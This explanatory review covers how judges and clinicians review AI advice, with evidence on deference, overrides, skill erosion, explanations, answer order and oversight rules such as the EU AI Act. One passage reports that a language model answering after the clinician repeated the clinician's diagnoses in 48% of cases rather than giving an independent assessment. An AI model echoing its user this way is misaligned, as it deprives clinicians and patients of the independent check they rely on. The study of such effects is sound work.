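Physicians treated far more of the patients with the high-sensitivity label, and rated the drug about 20 points more effective for them. In the experiment with the working drug, physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification after seeing all 60 patients. The average was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it more reliable did not follow the labels measurably more than the others. Vinas and colleagues did not ask about reliability in the experiment with the useless drug.

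### How the physicians' choices concealed the error

With the working drug, a physician could have discovered that the labels were wrong by comparing only treated patients, since 70% recovered under either label. But someone who just remembered how many patients of each type recovered would have concluded that the labels were right. About 65% of the high-sensitivity patients recovered, compared with 48% of the low-sensitivity patients, because the physicians had acted on the labels and given the drug to more of the first group. They left about 13 low-sensitivity patients untreated, and the drug would have led to six or seven more recoveries among them.

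A physician needed to see what happened to untreated patients to learn that the other drug was useless. On average, physicians left only seven high-sensitivity patients untreated. A physician who treated every patient in a group would see 70% of them recover and couldn't know that the same share would have recovered without the drug. The average ratings for high-sensitivity patients were close to 70 in both experiments, so many physicians may have judged the drug by the recovery rate of treated patients alone. However, that would not explain the lower ratings for low-sensitivity patients.

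Bail judges face a similar obstacle, because they never learn how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released.

The physicians' trust in the labels was partly reasonable. With so few patients, the difference in recovery between the types of treated patients has a margin of error of nearly 30 points, so someone with good reason to trust the AI could still have believed there was a modest difference. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a physician knows nothing else about the disease. They did not tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI, and many may have assumed that somebody had.

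The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. Across all 60 patients, the results would typically have shown a difference of zero, give or take about 23 points, yet the average ratings were 47 and 68. A rating of 50 was described as "moderately effective", which is wrong for a drug that does nothing, even if some physicians did not understand the scale as a difference between recovery rates.

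The experiments also don't show that AI caused this, because no group saw the same labels from another source. The team had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without describing the classification as AI-based, so people may be just as slow to question any label that appears authoritative.

### How weaker skill and missing feedback could combine

Together, the colonoscopy and drug studies suggest how review could deteriorate without anyone noticing, though neither study tests this. A reviewer needs skill to see the AI's errors, and needs feedback about those errors to maintain that skill and to know how far to trust the AI. Continued use of AI could weaken both the skill and the feedback.

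In colonoscopy, doctors get better feedback on the AI's false alarms than on its misses. Laboratory tests can show that tissue the AI marked and the doctor removed was harmless. But if both the AI and the doctor miss an adenoma, nobody finds out at the time, and perhaps nobody ever will unless a cancer develops. The doctor's own search is the main immediate source of evidence about what the AI overlooks.

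Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas. The AI marks 90, and the doctor finds 6 of the other 10. As far as the doctor can tell, the AI has missed 6 of 96, or about 6%. If the doctor becomes less attentive and finds only 3 of the 10, the AI seems to have missed 3 of 93, or about 3%. The AI's apparent miss rate has halved although the AI has not changed, which gives the doctor a reason to search even less carefully. The total found has fallen only from 96 to 93, so the doctor's decline would be hard to notice without an audit of their unaided skill.

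No one knows whether this happens in practice. The Polish study does not establish that AI made the doctors less attentive, and detection did not decline in Japan. The physicians in the drug experiments had no experience of the invented disease, so they had no skill to lose, and they saw every patient's outcome immediately. Doctors in a clinic get less feedback from their own cases but can draw on patients' histories, colleagues and published research. To test the idea, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, tell half of those using it what it had missed, and then measure everyone's performance without it.

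## What the cases share, where they differ, and which conditions matter

In the table, a net gain means better results than reviewers had without the AI, which may still be worse than the AI alone.

| Reviewers | More accurate alone | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city | Unaided judges not tested; the algorithm beat 90% of judges who saw its scores | Misconduct under the judge, the algorithm and a lottery | Random overriding by most judges, possibly inversion |
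| Bail judges in Wisconsin and Kentucky | Wisconsin: the judge, at the tool's own cutoff; Kentucky: not measured | Wisconsin: errors with and without scores; Kentucky: bail before and after a law | More agreement with the advice, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Radiologists reading chest X-rays | The AI, against 78% of radiologists | Stated probabilities with and without the AI | No average gain, but not random |
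| Radiologists reading mammograms | Not measured in the planted-error experiment or the Swedish trial | Ratings after planted errors; cancers found in screening | Deference in the experiment, net gain in the trial |
| Pathologists | The AI, slightly, at finding carcinomas | The same slides with and without the AI | Net gain, with some deference |
| Physicians advised by language models | The model, on dermatology questions | Answers before and after advice; scores with planted errors | Net gain, with some deference |
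| Colonoscopy doctors, and physicians shown meaningless labels | Not measured; the labels were worthless | Detection without the AI over time; beliefs after 60 patients | Possible erosion in Poland, deference to the labels |

Only Angelova and colleagues, who studied the mid-Atlantic judges, compared reviewers with chance directly. The published counts allow a similar comparison for the French pathologists and the dermatology physicians who used CORA, and both groups did much better than chance. "No better than random" therefore applies only to one court, and the estimate for that court is uncertain.

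None of the cases clearly shows inversion. The mid-Atlantic judges come closest, since most seem to have done worse than a lottery, but the researchers did not measure how often the judges overrode right and wrong recommendations.

The judges seem to have done harm by overriding the algorithm too often, and the doctors by deferring to AI advice too often. Some of this contrast comes from study design. Several of the medical experiments included many deliberate errors, which made deference easy to see, while the bail study could measure only the overall result of departing from the algorithm.

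### When most overrides are mistakes

A hospital would be misled if it judged its reviewers by how often their overrides turned out to be right, as an experiment on ear disease shows. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three professors and ten residents in Seoul to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum, then to diagnose them again three months later with an AI's answer on the screen. For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic middle ear disease, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI was right on 95 of the images.

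In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians then accepted the AI's diagnosis 395 times and rejected it 104 times. They were right in only 33 (32%) of the rejections. This looks like evidence that they could not tell good advice from bad.

The same counts show that they could:

- Of the 395 diagnoses they accepted, 379 were right and 16 were wrong.
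- In the 33 cases where they rejected the AI and were right, the AI must have been wrong.
- In the other 71 rejections, the clinician ended up wrong. The AI was either right or wrong in a different way, since there were three options.

If the AI was right in all 71 of those cases, clinicians rejected 33 of 49 pieces of wrong advice (67%) and 71 of 450 pieces of right advice (16%). If it was wrong in some of them, the first rate is higher and the second is lower, so the discrimination is at least 51 percentage points.

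Most of the clinicians' 104 rejections of AI advice were still mistakes. The AI was wrong on five images, and 13 clinicians read each one, for a total of 65 readings with wrong advice. They accepted the advice in 16 of those readings, so at most 49 of the rejections could have been of wrong advice. Mistaken rejections were the majority because right advice outnumbered wrong advice by roughly nine to one in the disagreements, while clinicians were only four or five times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

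Rejecting 104 of the 499 diagnoses at random would have caught only 10 or 12 of the AI's errors, whereas the clinicians caught at least 33. They still did worse than the AI alone, with final accuracy of 86.6% to 93.8%, depending on the group, compared with the AI's 95.0%. A manager who looked only at the success rate of overrides would wrongly conclude that these clinicians had no judgment. Looking only at how well they distinguished the AI's errors from its correct diagnoses could lead the manager to think, also wrongly, that they were improving on the AI.

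The result depends on five AI errors. The researchers had also removed every image on which two specialists disagreed, which probably made the remaining errors easier to spot. They counted clinicians as accepting the AI's diagnosis if they gave the same one after giving a different one three months earlier, but some may have changed their minds without the AI's help. In 33 other readings, clinicians who had first made the same correct diagnosis as the AI switched to a wrong one, even though they could see the AI's answer. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation between readings.

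### What larger collections of studies show

Like the clinicians in Seoul, people often improve with an AI's help but do not match the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine results measured on different scales.

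On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human review of AI advice.

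Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is slightly biased against the combination, because the better score in a small experiment is often partly due to luck. The experiments also varied greatly, and many used online workers or students, so the averages don't predict what will happen in any particular hospital or court.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Far fewer experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some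 of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one, which makes it less likely that the poor combined performance was specific to older software.

In medicine, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes the same review as finding that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Doing no better than the AI is a milder result than doing worse, and the two are easy to confuse in summaries of this research.

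Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, seems more optimistic because most of them reported benefits. But the studies defined effectiveness in different ways and mostly measured short-term performance on a task. A study can also report a benefit over unaided clinicians even if the AI alone would have done better.

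### Relative accuracy

Researchers understand less well why review helps in some settings and not others. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles for *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found only 45 relevant studies. The best supported of the possible conditions is whether the reviewer or the AI is more accurate alone.

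Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and others in which two tasks produced very different results, even though the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, well above what either people or the AI scored alone.

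Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the hotel review results may have a simpler explanation. Reviewers who start from their own answer and move partway towards better advice will improve but still be less accurate than the AI. This can't explain the bird results, because moving partway towards a less accurate adviser doesn't make people more accurate than both the adviser and themselves alone unless they choose well when to move.

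In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) offer another explanation, which they call a dominance trap. They analyzed seven clinical case studies and found that a large advantage for the AI can reduce people's efforts to correct it. A reviewer who has seen the AI be right many times may stop looking for its mistakes. In the chest X-ray experiment, however, the radiologists gave a more accurate AI too little weight.

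Most of the cases fit the pooled result. The mid-Atlantic judges, most of the X-ray radiologists and the dermatology physicians all had advisers more accurate than they were, and did worse than the advisers would have done alone. The French pathologists are an exception. An AI was slightly better than they were at finding carcinomas, and with its help they outperformed it, but that result depends on six slides. In Wisconsin, the judge was more accurate than the tool's recommendations, and seeing them did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy.

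Relative accuracy is therefore a good predictor, but researchers have not isolated it as a cause, because experiments with a stronger AI also tend to involve different tasks and different people. To test whether it is a cause, researchers would have to vary only the AI's accuracy.

### Independence of the two opinions

A reviewer can correct only the AI errors that the reviewer doesn't share. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI is wrong in 100 and a physician working alone is wrong in 200. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 20 cases, and the physician would have known the right answer in about 80 of the AI's 100 errors. If the same confusing cases mislead them both, they might both be wrong in 80, leaving only 20 errors for the physician to catch, even though each is as accurate as before.

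Campagner and colleagues show that a physician and an AI together can do better than either alone despite automation bias, as long as their errors overlap little. So a hospital that finds that its physicians sometimes defer to the AI can't conclude from that alone that the AI is doing harm.

There is good experimental evidence that the order in which a clinician and a language model work can stop their answers from being independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial by Everett and others. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list contained all of them in only 3%. Lopez and colleagues found the same tendency in other models in their steering experiments.

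It is less certain that protecting independence improves final decisions. The X-ray study suggests that it might, because treating the AI's reading as separate evidence explained much of the harm from uncertain predictions, but that conclusion comes from a statistical model. The review of 52 clinical studies seems to point the other way. Results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other. But the studies differ in many ways besides the order of work, so this doesn't show that early advice is better.

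### Useful private information

Reviewers can make different errors from the AI when they have information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl called the extreme examples "broken leg" cases, after the example of a formula that predicts a person will go to the cinema when that person's leg is in plaster. Private information is also close to a logical requirement for beating an AI that is better on average. According to Campagner and colleagues, Peng and others have shown that a rule for combining two opinions generally can't beat both if it uses only their overall accuracy. The reviewer needs some clue about which opinion to trust in the particular case, such as an extra fact or something the reviewer sees in the same image.

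The X-ray experiment comes closest to directly testing whether private information matters. In it, the clinical history helped radiologists slightly by the main standard. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2023 version of the study as finding that AI predictions improved decisions only when radiologists also had contextual information. We would expect this if private information matters, but the finding comes from an early version of the research.

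Only the better bail judges seem to have gained from facts the algorithm left out, so having more facts than the algorithm isn't enough. Before an institution relies on reviewers' extra facts as a reason for review, it should check whether those facts predict errors in the advice.

### The cost of disagreeing

Albright's Kentucky study is strong evidence that a recommendation can change a judge's decisions without changing what the judge knows about the defendant, perhaps by shifting the blame for mistakes. Mock-jury experiments have examined a similar incentive for physicians.

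The Kentucky study shows something that causes judges to override recommendations, but not what makes their overrides good. If disagreeing has worse consequences for reviewers, they will probably hold back in some cases where they are right and some where they are wrong. When judges elsewhere followed more recommendations to detain just before an election, misconduct hardly changed, which suggests that the overrides they gave up had done little good or harm.

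*Man and machine* concludes from the wider research that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Experience

Less experienced people often gain more from AI but are worse at rejecting its mistakes. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, which pooled studies published up to 2022, concluded that clinicians with the least experience may benefit most. But in the mammography experiment with planted errors, inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. The ear study shows how both can be true. The bounds in the table are calculated the same way as before.

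| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | At least 85% | At most 24% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | At least 74% | At most 10% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | At least 47% | At most 18% |

Junior residents gained the most because the AI was nearly always right when they disagreed with it, so accepting its answer was usually an improvement even for someone who was poor at spotting its errors. The professors caught the largest share of wrong advice but also rejected the most correct advice, and they finished behind the senior residents. There were only three professors, and between 13 and 19 clear cases of wrong advice per group, so the differences could easily be peculiar to these people and images.

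Years of experience did not reliably predict performance with the AI among the X-ray radiologists or the mid-Atlantic judges. Researchers also can't assign experience at random, and experienced doctors differ from beginners in many other ways. Where experience does help, it is most likely because it makes people more accurate on their own. If so, a hospital would learn more from testing reviewers' accuracy without the AI than from their job titles.

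### Time

There is little evidence that rushed reviewers do worse. In the German-led pathology experiment, people under a ten-second timer did not give up more correct answers for wrong advice, although they relied on the AI somewhat more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a possible link between heavier workload and a smaller benefit from AI. Each standard deviation of extra workload roughly halved the AI's estimated effect on the odds of success, but the uncertainty interval ran from a reduction of about four-fifths to a slight increase.

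In the ear study, clinicians took a median of three seconds per image, with or without the AI, and still rejected most of the wrong advice, so a short review time does not necessarily mean a poor review. Trained reviewers can sometimes recognise a familiar pattern at a glance, but this is unlikely to apply to a long medical record or a bail file, where they have to read the relevant facts first.

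The effects of months or years of use are even less certain, given the conflicting colonoscopy results.

### Feedback

Feedback is the most intuitively appealing of the conditions, but it has the least direct evidence. None of the seven cases compares reviewers who learned whether their overrides were right with reviewers who did not. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges who did badly in the first half of their time in the data also did badly in the second half. This could be because they never learned about their mistakes, but it could also be because some judges are better than others and feedback makes little difference.

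The drug experiments suggest that even immediate feedback may not help reviewers if they don't see what would have happened under the other choice. An AI's early record can also mislead them, as in the mammography experiment.

Hospitals could gather better evidence from decisions they already record. For example, the American hospital system that introduced an AI to look for lung clots could have told radiologists which of the findings they rejected were real, then tested whether this feedback improved their later overrides.

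## Designs meant to make review count

In several of the medical experiments, reviewers could partly tell good advice from bad, but their overrides still introduced more errors than they corrected. Some designs try to improve reviewers' judgment of the advice, mainly by explaining it. Others remove the need to judge the advice, or measure how well reviewers judge it. Researchers have repeatedly tested explanations and the order of work, but none of the court and hospital studies described so far tested limiting overrides to skilled reviewers or planting known errors in everyday work.

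### Explanations that seemed to help radiologists

Developers add explanations so that reviewers can follow the AI's reasoning and notice where it goes wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

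Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the AI's diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures don't support this well. Radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning and about 72% when they saw little or none. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a brief answer, and radiologists accepted slightly more of its correct diagnoses. By rough arithmetic, these two differences account for all of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, although this restriction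 also removed cases where it might have helped most. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

The ranked list did worse. Radiologists followed its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities. The list's top diagnosis was also wrong in seven cases, more than in the other formats, and some of those errors may have been more believable.

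### Explanations that made lay people defer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. The AI's prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With a written explanation from a language model, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1 points.

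The explanation therefore made reviewers defer more to the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. It still produced the best average result, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same, a prediction with an explanation would produce worse results than a prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

In the same study, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming a skin condition from a photograph. They gained most when shown only the AI's prediction, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient to its errors. But working alone, they had named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could overturn few correct answers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, adds that medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably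 more than experienced physicians did.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most to the AI were also the least accurate without it, so they had the most to gain from its advice but were the least able to notice its errors.

### Following more without judging better

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the difference between following advice and judging it. With advice that was right 75% of the time, 240 people decided whether asking prices were reasonable. Some saw only an overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. Right advice accounted for 20.8 percentage points of that figure, and wrong advice for 9.7.

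The table gives rejection rates for this experiment and for the radiologists. The radiologists' figures are rough calculations from the published rates and group sizes.

| People and display | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, little or no explanation | 72% | 11% | 61 points |
| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 8% | 62 points |
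| Car buyers, overall verdict only | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| Car buyers, separate verdicts added | 36% | 28% | 9 points |
| Car buyers, explanation added | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Car buyers, both added | 35% | 23% | 13 points |

The display changed discrimination by at most a few points within each experiment, but the gap between the two experiments is about 50 points. The tasks and the AI's errors differed, but much of that gap probably comes from what radiologists know about scans and disease. Someone who is told how the AI reached its answer but can't check that explanation against the scan or the car still has little idea whether the answer is right.

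Car buyers also took agreement between the photograph and specification verdicts as a sign that the advice was right. When the two matched, seeing both lowered the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%, even though the advice was no more accurate in those cases and both verdicts came from the same model. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing both had no effect.

The findings on explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to. Explanations often raise accuracy by leading people to accept more of the AI's advice, but in most of the experiments there is no sign that people catch more of its errors.

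There may be exceptions among specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI that gives explanations in dermatologists' own terms. Its 2024 preprint reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with these explanations than with predictions alone, whatever their experience. A similar earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found more trust and confidence but no significant gain in accuracy. The heatmaps in the Milan mammogram experiment may be another exception.

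Explanations cost reading time. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words per case, about three times as long as its brief answer.

### Answering before the AI

An easier change is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer first or to see the AI's suggestion first. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

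A trial with 70 American physicians, by contrast, seems to favor having the AI go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that assesses a case alongside the clinician, then shows where the two assessments agree and differ and comments on each diagnosis. The AI went first in one group and the clinician in the other. Clinicians scored 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

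The two results are compatible. The AI in the trial scored about 87% alone and clinicians without it scored 75%, so drawing clinicians towards its answers was likely to raise their scores. Xu and colleagues' finding concerns the cases where the AI was wrong. Answering first should therefore help most where the AI's errors are common, or rare but dangerous, and it may lower average accuracy elsewhere.

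It is less clear from the trial whether comparing the assessments helped. The 75% baseline comes from the same clinicians' first answers, before they saw the AI's view, so reconsidering the case may explain part of their improvement. After seeing the AI's view, they improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Everett and colleagues did not report how often clinicians rejected right and wrong suggestions, so the clinicians' ability to tell them apart is unknown.

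When the AI gave its opinion second, it often repeated the clinician's diagnoses instead of providing independent ones, and in 10% of cases it never displayed the comparison.

Everett and colleagues credit the structure for the gain, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so familiarity may have helped too. Clinicians who went first averaged 688 seconds per case, only about a minute longer than the AI-first group.

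### A second person in place of advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose never showing reviewers the AI's advice. In their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person reviews only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

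If people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a* and their errors are unrelated, then

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*.

The method gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, when the AI is wrong but both people are right, or when the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the method is right 92.8% of the time and needs a second person in 26% of cases. With the same AI, but people who are right less than 75% of the time, the method does worse than the AI alone.

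Berger and colleagues tested the idea on 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. They paired answers that people had given without AI and worked out what the method would have decided. In every dataset, the method was more accurate than people who saw AI advice, by 4.45 points on average (interval 3.7 to 5.3). Where the AI also explained its advice, the method did clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people identified barely better than chance, so the second person's answer was close to random.

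The gain did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who was right | Right final answer when the person saw the advice | Right final answer when a second person decided |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. A second person often made the same mistake as the AI, probably because the same cases are hard for both. The method still made fewer errors overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that keeps reviewers mainly to stop rare, serious AI errors should therefore hesitate to adopt it.

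It also takes more of people's time, since the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of its advantage may come simply from having that person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role. In their data, the weakest third of participants gained 17 points over AI advice when a strong performer settled their disagreements. But nobody in the datasets worked this way, and a real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, which might make them more careful or more hesitant.

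### Giving the AI a different job

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol go further and want AI and radiologists to do separate work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial, which describes three arrangements:

- The AI does the early work, such as gathering background from a patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
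- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and they share the rest.

The first two largely remove the problem of judging an AI diagnosis, because the AI doesn't offer one. But they create a different checking task. If the AI's summary leaves out an earlier cancer, a radiologist who relies on it has no doubtful diagnosis to prompt a check. Checking every summary against the full record would use up much of the time saved.

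The third arrangement has the most evidence behind it, since the calculation from the chest X-ray experiment favoured dividing cases and the Swedish trial sorted mammograms by risk. But a radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so it did not test letting the AI clear patients alone. A hospital that let the AI do this would need radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared scans, or it would rarely learn what the AI had missed.

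Rajpurkar and Topol present their framework as a proposal and call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. A pilot would also have to measure the cost of reorganising the work.

### Overrides only for reviewers with a good record

If only some people override well, an institution could let those people depart from the advice and have everyone else follow it. The mid-Atlantic bail study offers some support for this, because judges who did poorly in the first half of their cases usually did poorly in the second, but it also shows that choosing the right people would be hard.

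If there are two possible decisions and a reviewer's overrides are right 60% of the time, the reviewer improves on the AI alone. But after 100 overrides with known outcomes, the margin of error is still about 10 points, so the record would be barely distinguishable from chance. An average judge in that court made only about 110 overrides in three and a half years, and more than half were detentions, which the court could not check against an outcome.

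Choosing the reviewers with the best records also means choosing some who were lucky. An institution could reduce this problem by choosing reviewers based on one set of cases and checking them on another, but that would take even longer.

Letting only some judges override the advice causes the most problems in unusual cases. A judge without that power might be the only one who knows that a defendant's record is wrong. That judge could refer the case to a colleague who has the power, but this would cause delay and add work for the few people considered fit to override.

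### Known errors in the queue

Researchers have used planted errors to study mammography and diagnosis with language models. A hospital could make them part of routine practice by occasionally showing a reviewer wrong advice on a past case with a known answer, then revealing the error. This would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes and give them the feedback they usually lack.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with an AI that is 99% accurate sees one real error every two days on average. Adding one planted error a day would triple the number of errors the radiologist sees and increase the reading by about 2%.

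Testing reviewers with planted errors could make them more suspicious of all advice, including advice that is right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pieces of advice are right, and the tests raise the share of wrong advice that reviewers reject from 30% to 50% and the share of right advice they reject from 10% to 15%. Reviewers would catch 20 more errors but introduce 45 new ones by rejecting right advice, while their score on the planted errors improved. The hospital would therefore have to test reviewers on right advice too.

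Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the AI's own past mistakes would make a better test of reviewers. Using past cases would also protect current patients, as long as the test results could never enter anyone's medical record.

### Tests without the AI

A hospital would have to test reviewers without the AI to learn whether they could still do the work alone, because planted errors can't measure that. Ideally, it would test them before introducing the AI and then at regular intervals.

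The Polish colonoscopy study was close to such an audit, but it also shows that ordinary work is a poor way to audit individual doctors, because each one does too few examinations. A clinic would need about 800 examinations by one doctor before the AI was introduced and 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%. The 19 doctors in the Polish study did 795 examinations before and 648 after in total.

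A set of stored images with known answers would need far fewer cases. It suits radiology and pathology better than colonoscopy, where part of the skill is moving the camera. Test sets take specialists' time to build, and reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested. AI-free days measure reviewers under more natural conditions, but if the AI helps, patients on those days receive worse care.

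### Logs that count right and wrong overrides

Many hospitals could at least record what happens after a clinician overrides a software recommendation. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Disagreement* that clinicians override 46% to 96% of software alerts about medication, depending on the study, and argue that these overrides contain useful information. They propose recording the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected it, what the clinician did instead and how the patient fared.

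These designs also separate overrides by cause. A clinician may know something the software doesn't, disagree with it on the same facts, lack time, be bound by a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart drug might refer the patient to a cardiologist instead of prescribing it. A simple log would record that referral as a judgment that the drug was wrong.

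Clinicians don't usually state these causes, so the software would have to infer them. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, a company that uses such a system, and have not yet reported whether the framework's predictions hold. They also want to train the AI on the overrides, which could make it worse if the overrides are no better than chance.

A log has to cover accepted advice as well as overrides to measure how well reviewers tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A hospital that investigates only overrides never finds the errors its reviewers let through. It could follow up a random sample of accepted advice, but if 5% of that advice is wrong, 200 checks would find only about 10 errors.

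## Rules, liability and the case for removing the reviewer

Laws that require people to review AI advice mostly specify who the reviewer should be and what powers they should have. Neither the EU's AI Act nor a new Arizona law on insurance denials seems to require anyone to show that review catches errors. Some critics want governments to require this evidence before a tool goes into use. Others think that for some medical tasks, AI will soon do better without a physician reviewing it.

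### What the EU asks of reviewers and their employers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most clinical AI tools and some systems used in criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

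Article 26 also requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

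In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that would help companies show compliance were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cooley gives a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include some courts and public hospitals.

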